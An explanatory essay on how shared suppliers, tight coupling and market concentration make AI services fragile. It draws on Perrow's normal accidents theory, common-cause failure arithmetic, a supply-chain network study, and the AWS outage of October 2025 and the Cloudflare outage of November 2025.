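# How shared infrastructure, tight coupling and concentrated suppliers make AI deployments fragile

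## What makes a system fragile: dependence, coupling and concentration

An artificial intelligence (AI) service such as a chatbot depends on a long chain of suppliers. The company behind the app may have built the model, but it often rents its computers from a cloud provider, which runs data centres and leases out the machines inside them. The cloud provider buys electricity from a utility, and it usually buys chips from a firm that designs them and pays another firm to manufacture them. The AI stack is the full set of layers an AI service needs: materials and chips, power, data centres, cloud and network services, software, models and applications.

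Two competing chatbots can share most of these layers, so a fault in a shared layer can stop both. Systemic fragility is the tendency of a local fault to become a failure of many services or sectors. The concern is older than AI, and sociologists and reliability engineers developed most of the vocabulary while studying nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. They still disagree about how much of the danger good management can remove.

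### One request, from the app to the power line

When somebody types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone needs the numerical address of the chatbot's servers, which it gets from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The request then often passes through the machines of a network company that filters out attacks and automated traffic before they reach the chatbot's servers. A login check follows, which may run on yet another company's software. None of these steps involves AI, but a fault in any of them leaves the user with an error message even when the model is working.

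After the user logs in, the application fetches the earlier part of the conversation from a database, adds the company's standing instructions and passes the text to the model. A large model is a file of numbers too big for a single chip, so serving software splits it across several accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks) and coordinates them. That software needs drivers, an operating system and code libraries that thousands of other companies also use. Many applications have no model of their own and send the text over the internet to a model company, so the request goes through a second set of addresses, filters and logins before the model runs.

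The accelerators sit in racks in a data centre, which mainly supplies them with electricity and carries away their heat. The electricity comes from a regional grid that also serves homes, hospitals and other data centres. It arrives over a high-voltage line and passes through transformers. If the supply fails, batteries can carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Each accelerator was made in a factory that may be on another continent and that relies on specialised suppliers for machines, gases and chemicals.

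A request answered on a phone within seconds relies on every layer, but users notice some failures much sooner than others. If the DNS lookup fails, the user notices at once. If the grid fails, the batteries and generators determine whether anyone notices. If the chip factory stops, users may notice nothing for months, because the chips already in the racks keep working and the stoppage affects repairs and expansion instead. A claim that AI "depends on" something is therefore hard to assess without knowing how soon its failure would affect users.

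### Dependence is not yet fragility

A service depends on an input if it cannot work without that input. Every service depends on something, so we can learn little about a service's fragility from dependence alone. We also need to know how fast the loss of an input spreads, whether anyone can see the loss coming, and whether a replacement exists.

Tight coupling is a link between parts with so little slack that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who brought the term into the study of accidents, borrowed it from mechanics. In a passage reproduced in *When Accidents Are Normal*, he writes that it means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Slack can be stock on a shelf, spare machines or time, such as the few minutes of power that a data centre's batteries provide.

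A system is interactively complex when its parts are linked in ways that operators neither planned for nor can easily see. Such a system need not be tightly coupled. In AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a short review of Perrow's book for a US health agency, the reviewer judges that many health care organisations are complex in this sense but that only hospitals are also tightly coupled, since a process under way there has to finish within a certain time. A conveyor belt, by contrast, is tightly coupled but quite simple, because anyone can see that stopping it stops the next work station. Still, the two properties tend to grow together. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that each additional tight link gives the parts of a system another way to affect one another.

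Concentration is the supply of an input by few firms, sites or countries. It is different from fragility, though public debate often treats the two as the same. A supply failure stops a user when the time to recover (how long the input takes to return) is longer than the time to survive (how long the user can run without new deliveries). Suppose one supplier makes 90% of the world's supply of a gas, its customers store a year's worth, and its plant would need three months to restart after a fire. The market is highly concentrated, but a fire would not interrupt any customer. Now suppose another supplier makes a seal that accounts for a tiny part of a chip factory's spending. The factory keeps two weeks of seals and would need six months to test and approve a substitute, so a fire at the seal maker would stop the factory in the third week.

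The seal is a chokepoint, a concentrated input that users cannot replace quickly, so whoever controls it can cut them off. A fire can interrupt the supply, but so can a deliberate decision by the supplier or by a government with authority over the supplier.

Concentration can also make individual organisations more reliable, a benefit that critics sometimes overlook. A hospital that moves its records from its own unreliable server to a well-run cloud will probably have fewer outages. If twenty hospitals in one city move to the same cloud, each will probably be more reliable day to day, but a single outage can now make all twenty lose access to their records at once. In a related point about physical hazards, Perrow (2012) argues in *Getting to Catastrophe* that accumulations of dangerous substances, of people in risky places and of political power in infrastructure industries all increase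 the damage when something goes wrong.

Several services can go down together in two ways. In a cascade, each failure causes the next. For example, one chatbot stops, its users switch to a rival, and the extra load brings the rival down. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, such as a fault at a DNS company that both chatbots use. The two kinds of failure look the same to users but need different remedies. Spare capacity at the rival would help it handle the extra users but would not help with the DNS fault.

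*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, notes that after almost five decades of analysis the field has no generally accepted definition of these failures. The definition they consider perhaps the most comprehensive, from 1980, expressly excludes cascades. They also usefully separate the root cause, such as a maintenance error, from whatever exposes several parts to it at once, such as the same design, software, staff or location. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all its engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three newly fitted oil plugs. The extra engines gave no protection because the mechanics had made the same mistake on each one.

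### Regions, zones and the control plane

Cloud providers try to stop faults from spreading by dividing their systems into regions and availability zones. A region is a geographic area, and an availability zone is a separately powered group of data centres within it (sometimes just one) that the provider intends to fail independently of the others. Every Amazon Web Services (AWS) region has at least three zones. According to the company's guide to fault isolation (AWS, 2024), the zones in a region are up to about 100 km apart. One flood or failed substation should not reach two zones at that distance, but they are close enough to synchronise copies of data within milliseconds.

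Cloud software also separates the control plane, which starts, stops and connects machines, from the machines doing users' work. The control plane is more complicated and, according to AWS, more likely to fail, so AWS designs running machines to keep working without it. Customers can apply the same principle. If a service needs six machines, its owner can run nine, three in each of three zones, and then lose an entire zone without having to start any new machines. This requires 50% more machines. Spare capacity nearly always costs money, so systems seldom have as much as engineers would like.

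The divisions have exceptions. AWS runs the control plane of its DNS service in a single region, us-east-1, in northern Virginia. Creating a load balancer (a component that spreads traffic across machines) in another region requires a new DNS record, and the request for that record goes to Virginia. AWS lists fifteen services with this kind of dependence and says the list is not exhaustive. A European company whose emergency plan begins with "create a new load balancer" therefore depends on Virginia, and may well not know it. The dependence is documented, but few people check their emergency plans against a cloud provider's documentation. AWS advises creating such components in advance.

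### Perrow's argument and the reply to it

Perrow came to the subject in 1979 through a position paper on Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where operators misunderstood a small local problem that grew into a partial meltdown. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* starts from the observation that parts of any large system will sometimes fail. In an interactively complex system, two or more minor failures can combine in a way that designers did not expect and operators cannot understand at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads while the operators are still working out what is wrong. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part with its own links to the system. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part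 of the core melted.

Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents whatever their managers do. His title calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they can be rare. He thought society should consider giving up a system that could cause catastrophic damage and can't be redesigned. For other systems, he recommended modules, which are self-contained units whose failures stay inside them. An availability zone is roughly a module in this sense.

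Perrow's theory is narrower than its reputation suggests, because he reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tried hard to be safe and the system failed anyway. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on bad management. He treats the 2008 financial crisis similarly because people had been giving warnings for years, though tight coupling let the losses spread. Complexity and coupling can thus make an accident worse without causing it, and many claims about fragile infrastructure are of this weaker kind.

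Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, granted that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in theory and experience, but pointed to organisations that perform difficult and dangerous tasks every day and almost never fail badly. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and the Berkeley group also studied air traffic control and the management of a Californian electricity grid. The researchers credited this reliability to technical skill, constant attention to small problems, a readiness to learn from them, and a habit of letting the person nearest the trouble act. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

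It is hard to say what would settle the matter. Perrow's side points to accidents in which trivial faults combined and the backups failed or made things worse. The Berkeley side points to long safety records. The magazine Flight Safety Australia, in *Safety in mind*, reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are raw counts, not adjusted for the amount of flying, and carriers also acquired angled decks and better landing aids over the decades, so organisation cannot explain the whole fall. Near misses are no more decisive. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected alarming ones from the history of American nuclear weapons, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a reader can take them as proof of either luck or sound defences.

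Leveson and colleagues, who are mostly engineers, think both camps have misclassified their examples. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. He put manufacturing among the safer kinds, but oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. In a note they quote, he conceded that he may have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Air traffic control, one of the Berkeley examples, is safe on their account because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Its good record therefore does not show that an organisation can run a tightly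 coupled system safely, and if anything supports Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling.

This criticism seems right. Fragility and robustness are properties of particular designs rather than whole industries, and owners can change their designs if they are willing to pay for it. A fair test of Perrow's scheme would rate several designs for coupling and complexity before anyone looked at their accident records. Perrow himself said that the scheme needed testing on systems outside his original set.

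The Berkeley findings may also apply poorly to AI services. Dulac and colleagues quote the group's description of the organisations it studied as having "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", with stable and well-understood technology. A company that changes its models and serving software every few weeks does not meet those conditions, however careful its staff.

### What a second provider is worth

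The two sides disagree most about redundancy, the practice of keeping a backup. For users of AI, the practical question is how much protection a second provider offers. A short formula gives much of the answer.

Let each of two providers be down for a fraction *q* of the time, and let a share *b* of that downtime come from a cause that hits both at once. The shared part contributes *bq*. The remaining downtime of each provider is (1 − *b*)*q*, and if those remainders are independent, they coincide for a fraction equal to their product. So both providers are down for about

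*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

of the time. Take *q* = 1%, which means that each provider is down for nearly 88 hours a year. If the two share nothing, they are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or about 53 minutes. If 20% of the downtime has a shared cause, the total rises to about 18 hours.

| Share of downtime with a shared cause (*b*) | Both down, shared cause | Both down, coincidence | Total per year |
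|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 53 min | 53 min |
| 1% | 53 min | 52 min | 1 h 44 min |
| 5% | 4 h 23 min | 47 min | 5 h 10 min |
| 20% | 17 h 31 min | 34 min | 18 h 5 min |
| 30% | 26 h 17 min | 26 min | 26 h 43 min |

Even a *b* of 1% doubles the joint downtime. The shared cause causes more joint downtime than coincidence does when *b* is larger than *q*, so the more reliable the individual providers are, the smaller *b* has to be for this to happen.

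The formula is related to the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Their version for a pair of safety devices has the same two terms, with extra factors because an idle device may have been broken for some time before a test reveals it. Their slides also give figures to compare with the 20% in the example, which is an illustration and not a measurement. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, yields shares between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of device. A checklist from 1987 reaches 30% for the worst possible design and operation. Twenty per cent would therefore be high for equipment that engineers had deliberately kept separate. Two AI companies that rent from the same cloud have made no such effort, so their share could be even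 higher.

Adding backups does little to protect against a shared cause of failure. With *q* at 1% and *b* at 20%, a third provider exposed to the same cause cuts the joint downtime from about 18 hours a year to 17 and a half. Three independent providers would all be down together for about half a minute a year. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes on data centres, gives a more extreme example of ten components, each with a 1% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰. A common cause with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 raises that chance to about 1 in 10,000, which makes ten components barely better than two.

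The model has important limitations. It assumes that a shared cause always takes down every provider completely, though in practice a provider may only slow down. It gives total downtime but not the length of each outage, so 18 hours could mean one long outage or about two hundred five-minute interruptions, which a hospital and a student would rank quite differently. It also assumes that the user can switch providers, with accounts, data and software ready at the second one.

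The hardest part is estimating *b*. A customer can read each provider's uptime from a status page, but two providers may depend on the same supplier several layers down, one the customer has never heard of. The lecture notes rate a loss of electrical power as easy to anticipate and a design flaw shared by all the components as very hard. Estimating *b* for AI services has to start with finding out who supplies whom.

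## A map of who supplies whom in AI

AI companies seldom publish lists of their suppliers, but they announce many of their deals, and journalists report others. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used these announcements and reports to build a network of the organisations that supply, fund and work with one another.

The researchers started with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. For each provider and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software ran Google searches that paired the company's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". A language model then read each page twice. It listed each pair of connected organisations it found, with a sentence describing the connection, the supporting passage, and labels for the connection's type, direction and layer of the AI stack.

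To clean the results, the researchers dropped individual people, public statements, rivalries and deals that had ended. They merged different names for the same company, so DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google, and they removed organisations that appeared fewer than three times. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

A link in this network is a connection of one type between two organisations in one month. A partnership that the press writes about in ten different months therefore produces ten links, while a chip contract that both sides announced once and never discussed again produces one. Microsoft and OpenAI had an investment link in all 48 months, a partnership link in 47 and a supply link in 39, so this pair accounts for at least 134 links. The size of a deal doesn't affect the network. Press reports in February 2026 put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at anything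 from about $20 billion to $100 billion, and any amount in that range would produce the same links.

The researchers compared 50 random entries produced by the language model with their sources. Forty-five were correct, one had the wrong status, and they could not verify the other four. This suggests that the model invented few links, but the check did not measure how many it missed. The check covered only the page title, the two names, the type of link and its status. It did not cover direction or layer, and several of the results below depend on those.

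### Following a chain

The network is most useful for tracing indirect dependence. For example, OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. A company that buys an AI service from IBM and keeps Microsoft as a backup may therefore depend on OpenAI for both, in which case the backup offers much less protection than it seems to. These links can't establish which model runs a particular application, but they are a good reason for the company to ask IBM.

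Chains also show how closely the largest companies depend on each other. Counting only established supply links, Google has 426, Nvidia (the leading designer of AI chips) has 275 and Amazon has 198, yet each reaches between 1,017 and 1,019 organisations within two steps downstream. This is probably because the three supply one another, so the second step from any of them leads to the others' customers. A fault would not necessarily travel as far, since an organisation two steps away may use only one minor feature.

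### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is, is the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' shares. Squaring gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones. Suppose that four suppliers have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a market. The index is

0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42.

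A monopoly would have an index of 1, and four equal suppliers would have an index of 0.25. The reciprocal of the index is the number of equal suppliers that would give the same index. Here it is 1/0.42, or about 2.4, so this four-supplier market is about as concentrated as one with two or three equal suppliers.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all suppliers have the same share and close to 1 when one of many suppliers has everything. It equals the average gap between each supplier's share and every supplier's share (including its own, a gap of zero), divided by twice the average share. The four suppliers in the example have a Gini coefficient of 0.40.

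The two measures can differ widely. If 96 tiny firms with almost no sales entered the market, the index would stay at about 0.42 but the Gini coefficient would jump to about 0.98, even though customers would be no worse off. A market split equally between two firms has a Gini coefficient of 0, though the failure of either firm would remove half the supply. The index is therefore the better guide to fragility, although neither measure was designed to measure it.

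Cen and colleagues calculated both for established links between companies, using each company's share of the links in place of its share of sales.

| Links included | Companies | Gini coefficient | Share held by top 10% | Index | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 40 |
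| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |

A tenth of the companies hold 80% of the links. Compute and hardware is the most concentrated category, followed by models. But the concentration indices are surprisingly low. An index of 0.054 corresponds to about 18 companies with equal shares, which is hard to reconcile with a field in which one firm designs most of the chips.

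The counting method is probably part of the explanation. A company's share appears to include its links as both buyer and seller. If so, a monopolist that sold chips to all the other 739 companies would hold only half of the link ends, and its customers would hold the rest. The index would then be about 0.25 instead of 1. The researchers expect that weighting companies by revenue would give higher figures.

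The choice of starting companies has the opposite effect. Every search began with one of 36 names, so those companies had more chances to collect links. Nvidia is on the list, but its rivals AMD and Intel are not. Cen and colleagues note that the reciprocal for models, 28, is lower than 36, and they take this as a sign that the supply of models is concentrated and that their coverage is good. This seems too generous, because searching for 36 companies by name would tend to give them most of the links whatever the market looked like.

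### Who is upstream, and who connects the groups

To rank organisations from upstream to downstream, the researchers used a method called SpringRank. It treats each supply link as a spring that is at rest when the supplier sits exactly one step above its customer. The method gives every organisation *i* a height *s*ᵢ, choosing the heights that make the total of

(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − 1)²

over all links from a supplier *i* to a customer *j* as small as possible. In a simple chain of four companies, the heights are one step apart. If three companies supply one another in a circle, all three end up level.

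Among organisations with at least 50 links, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design, ranks furthest upstream with a score of 1.60. The United States (−0.79), India (−0.74), US federal agencies (−0.70) and the US military (−0.67) rank furthest downstream. This is roughly as expected, since a government department that buys a chatbot is downstream of every other layer of the stack.

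The details are less convincing. Crusoe, which rents out AI computing, ranks above Nvidia, perhaps because Nvidia also appears as a customer in many deals. ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines TSMC needs to make advanced chips, is not among the top six. SpringRank therefore shows an organisation's position in published deals, which can differ from its place in the physical supply chain. A low position also doesn't imply weakness, because the ranking leaves out regulation, and a government near the bottom may have the authority to stop suppliers near the top.

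Another measure identifies organisations that connect otherwise separate parts of the network. The Louvain algorithm sorts the organisations into groups with many links inside them and relatively few between them. One group includes OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and Oracle, another includes Anthropic, Amazon and US federal agencies, and a third includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. An organisation's cross-community degree is the number of organisations outside its group that it is linked to. Google has the highest, at 574, followed by OpenAI (496), Microsoft (459) and Nvidia (443).

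Cen and colleagues infer that "the network is sensitive to the failure of these actors". The measure alone can't support this, because this version of the network includes lawsuits, regulation and staff moves as well as supply. For instance, Disney's letter accusing Google of copyright infringement counts as a link, but it doesn't mean a Google outage would harm Disney. The measure can also miss a crucial supplier that has few customers. Among compute and hardware links, Nvidia has a cross-community degree of 165 and TSMC only 27, even though TSMC manufactures Nvidia's AI chips.

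The researchers also report that concentration rose while the number of organisations grew. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share of links fell during 2023, then trended upwards until mid-2026. The reciprocal of the index rose too. By the researchers' own definition, this means that links became spread more evenly or over more companies, so they are mistaken to describe it as a third measure of rising concentration. All three trends could still be right, because a stream of small newcomers, like the 96 tiny firms in the example, would raise the Gini coefficient while the leading companies lost some of their share. On this evidence, inequality between companies has grown, but it is doubtful whether users have become more dependent on a handful of suppliers.

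### What market shares add

Spending is a better guide than press coverage to how much users would lose if a supplier failed. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background paper for competition officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says the three largest cloud providers together hold over 60% of the global market. It lists three firms that each hold over 80% of their markets: ASML in advanced lithography machines, TSMC in the manufacture of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia in graphics processors for AI. Jackson and Hogg did not formally define these markets, and they say concentration is "not inherently problematic", since a large share can be the reward for years of costly research.

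Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of spending on cloud infrastructure has been fairly stable. It was 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's latest figures, which put the combined share back at 61%, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%.

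Squaring and adding all the shares in that report gives an index of about 0.136, the same as a market split equally among about seven providers. The three largest contribute 0.129 of this, down from 0.141 a year earlier, because Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three. Measured by spending, the cloud market became slightly less concentrated over the past year. The newcomers to Synergy's top ten include SpaceX, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%. They count as separate providers, although Anthropic leases computing capacity from SpaceX.

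Concentration within a country can also be much higher than the global average. The published edition, the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, reports market shares that competition authorities in France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea found in 2022 and 2023. Amazon's share ranged from 40% to 62%, Microsoft's from 10% to 35% and Google's from 5% to 10%. A 62% share would by itself bring the index to 0.38, nearly three times the global figure.

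### From concentration to fragility

Concentration does determine how large a gap a failed supplier would leave. In the example with four suppliers, losing the largest leaves 40% of the original supply, so the others would have to raise their output by 150% to make up the loss. If all four were the same size, the remaining three would have to raise theirs by only a third. If Amazon left the cloud market completely, the other providers would have to expand by about 35%. If Nvidia stopped supplying graphics processors, its rivals would have to produce at least five times as many as they do now.

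The hardware gap is far larger, but users would notice the cloud failure first, because chips already installed would keep working. Ranking the two risks by concentration would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about the next hour, though it might be the right order for someone planning a data centre to open in two years. The time to survive and the time to recover would settle which risk should rank higher, but neither the network nor the market shares include them.

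The network also doesn't show substitutes, whose availability varies a great deal between layers. Models are its second most concentrated category, yet a later OECD report says that prices have fallen and rivals have repeatedly contested the lead. A customer who is unhappy with one model company can probably find another, but an application built around one model may not work with a different one during an outage. Changing hardware is much harder. Jackson and Hogg explain that switching chip suppliers can require reconfiguring a data centre, updating its firmware and altering its cooling and power systems. Cloud customers may face long contracts and fees for moving their data out.

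The network's most important gaps concern these protections. It does not include private contracts, and a company that reserves machines with a second provider has little reason to issue a press release, so the network may make some users look more exposed than they are. It may also miss suppliers far from the 36 starting companies, such as makers of industrial gases or small components, especially when the news about them is not in English.

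Even a perfect record of contracts and spending would leave out the technical links that determine how far an outage spreads. For example, Amazon's other regions depend on DNS changes made in Virginia.

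## Cloud outages: Amazon in October 2025 and Cloudflare in November 2025

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, AWS software in northern Virginia deleted the internet address of one of the company's most important databases. Engineers restored the address after 2 hours 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted 14 hours 32 minutes. A month later, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic on its way to websites, cut users off from ChatGPT and Claude while the models were still running. Both companies published detailed accounts of how the faults spread.

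### How AWS deleted a live address

Customers rent the database, called DynamoDB, and many of AWS's own services also store their records in it. Programs look up its name in DNS to find the load balancers in front of it. Those load balancers change constantly, so AWS automated updates to the DNS records. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Programs called Enactors then copy the plan into DNS. AWS ran three Enactors, each in a different availability zone.

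Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. It then works through a list of names, updating each in turn. This is usually quick, so the result of the check still holds at the end of the list. On 19 October one Enactor (call it A) was unusually slow and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor (B) quickly applied one of the latest to every name. Two things then happened almost together:

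1. A reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over B's new one. A had made its check much earlier, so nothing stopped it.
2. B ran a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. A's plan was many generations old, so B deleted it, although it was now the live plan.

The deletion removed every address from the record. It also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

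Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition because it appears only when two processes happen to run in a particular order. The three Enactors protected the updates against a flood or a power failure in one zone, but they all had the same design and therefore the same flaw. The accident also required redundancy, since a single Enactor would have had no other to collide with. Repeating the check just before each write would probably have prevented the accident.

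### Why the repair did not end the outage

From 11:48 pm, programs in the region could not open new connections to DynamoDB through its public name. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and restored all the records by 2:25 am.

By then the fault had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A manager program in EC2 holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that the server is under its control. The program renews the lease by checking the server every few minutes, and those checks need the DynamoDB database. Without it, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines already running kept working, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease. Customers who requested new machines got an "insufficient capacity" error, even though the physical servers were in place and had power.

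When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases for the whole region at once. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, where a system is constantly busy but completes almost no work.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager looks after 3,000 servers and can handle 100 lease requests a minute, in order of arrival. Each lease lasts 50 minutes, so normally about 60 requests arrive each minute and no queue forms. If a request isn't handled within five minutes, it expires and the server sends a new one, but the expired request stays in the queue and takes just as long to handle. After a long database outage, all 3,000 servers send a request at once.

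| Minutes after the database returns | Requests in the queue | Of these, already expired | Servers with a lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 10 | 7,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| 15 | 9,000 | 6,500 | 500 |

The manager grants 500 leases in the first five minutes and then no more, because every request it reaches has already expired. The queue grows by 2,000 every five minutes. After 50 minutes, the 500 servers that got leases start to lose them too, because their renewal requests join the back of the same queue. The database works normally throughout. To keep up with the rush, the manager would need to handle 600 requests a minute, ten times its normal load. But if an engineer empties the queue at the start and admits only 100 requests a minute, all 3,000 servers have leases within half an hour.

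AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this failure and tried several measures before finding one that worked. At 4:14 am they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again. Restoring the leases took three hours and three minutes, longer than restoring the database.

EC2 could now start new machines, but the program that sent them their network settings had its own backlog. Until 10:36 am, many new machines started without a working connection.

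These delays also affected the load balancers. AWS runs health checks on its network load balancers and the machines behind them, and automatically withdraws any that fail. The health-check system began using new machines before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment they tested was healthy. The next check often succeeded, so working capacity kept disappearing from DNS and returning. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failovers that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 am engineers turned off automatic failover, which ended the connection errors. The failure illustrates Perrow's point that a safety device is another part that can fail.

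AWS has since said that it will limit how much capacity a load balancer can withdraw at once, test the lease manager's recovery at scale, and slow incoming work when queues grow long. These changes all loosen the coupling. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, but some customers of Redshift, its data warehouse, waited until 4:05 am the next day for service to recover. Redshift had tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and the replacements could not start.

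### What kept working

The most important protection was AWS's separation of running machines from the control plane, and it worked as intended, so machines that were running before the fault stayed up. A company that had enough spare machines already switched on and did not need DynamoDB could have got through much of the night without trouble. A company that ran few machines at night and added more each morning could not reliably add them until early afternoon US Eastern time.

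Customers who had paid for DynamoDB's global tables, which keep replicas in several regions, could still read and write to the replicas outside Virginia, although changes took a long time to copy to and from there.

The outage also affected functions outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers, including those using an account's root login, had trouble signing in to the management console in other regions. Some Redshift customers in every region could not run queries, because a defect made Redshift call a login service in Virginia. A company with a working copy of its service in Oregon might therefore have been unable to sign in and direct users to it.

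AWS's customer support switched successfully to its backup in another region, but the support site also relied on a system for account details. AWS had designed the site to keep working if that system did not respond. Instead, the system returned wrong data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Engineers often plan for a component to stop working, but less often for it to keep running and return bad data.

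*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. The effect on AI services is harder to establish, because AWS named no customers and none of those three is primarily an AI service. The clearest case is the AI search company Perplexity, whose chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, wrote on X that it was down because of a problem at AWS.

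### Cloudflare and the models nobody could reach

On 18 November 2025 much of Cloudflare's network began returning error pages to people visiting its customers' websites. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, published a post-mortem the same day.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file listing the request features it should consider. Cloudflare generates a new version of this file every five minutes and sends it to its machines around the world. That morning, engineers changed the access permissions of a database, which unintentionally made the query that builds the file return duplicate entries. The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 features and normally used about 60. The faulty file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of ignoring the extra entries or going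 back to the previous file.

The trouble started at about 11:20 UTC, and Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. They were updating the database cluster gradually, so some five-minute runs produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down, by coincidence. Engineers stopped the bad files from spreading and distributed an earlier good one. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

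ChatGPT and Claude come from rival companies and run on separate models, but visitors to both saw errors because their requests had to pass through Cloudflare first. Someone who kept a Claude subscription as a backup for ChatGPT could not rely on it that morning, at least on the web. In the earlier formula, this outage counts toward *b*, the share of downtime with a common cause.

Because AWS is divided into regions, most of the damage from its outage stayed in Virginia, where a long cascade followed. Cloudflare sent its faulty file everywhere within minutes, so the failure was not confined to one region, but engineers could undo most of the damage by replacing the file. Cloudflare distributes such files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and a filter that takes a day to update is not much use. It could still test each file on a few machines before sending it to the rest.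 It could also let traffic through unfiltered when the bot software fails, though websites would then have less protection at a time when an attacker might be causing the failure.

### Large clouds and the case for a second one

Defenders of large clouds can still argue that most users are better off with them. An outage of 14 hours 32 minutes is 0.17% of a year. A customer that was down for all of it but had no other downtime that year would have had 99.83% availability, and few companies do as well with a server in their own office. Large providers also have specialists working around the clock, and one repair restores service to every customer.

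As with the twenty hospitals that moved to one cloud, average reliability doesn't measure how many users fail at the same time. If 1,000 companies each have their own server, and each server is down for 1% of the year at random times, about ten are down at any moment, and more than 25 would very rarely be down together. If all the companies move to a single cloud that fails for 14 and a half hours a year, each company's downtime falls by about five-sixths, but all 1,000 are down during those hours.

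Whether simultaneous outages are worse for society than scattered ones depends on which services fail. Patients can go to another pharmacy if one pharmacy's system fails, so ten failures scattered over a country do little harm, but they have nowhere to go if every pharmacy's system fails on the same afternoon. For services that nobody needs urgently, such as photo editing, lower total downtime probably matters more. Both sides are therefore right about different quantities, and uptime data can't settle the dispute.

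In *Outage Chaos*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mir (2026) argues against concentration and proposes antitrust enforcement and interoperability rules. Interoperability would make it easier to switch providers during an outage. More competitors would help only if they did not share suppliers, as the Cloudflare outage shows.

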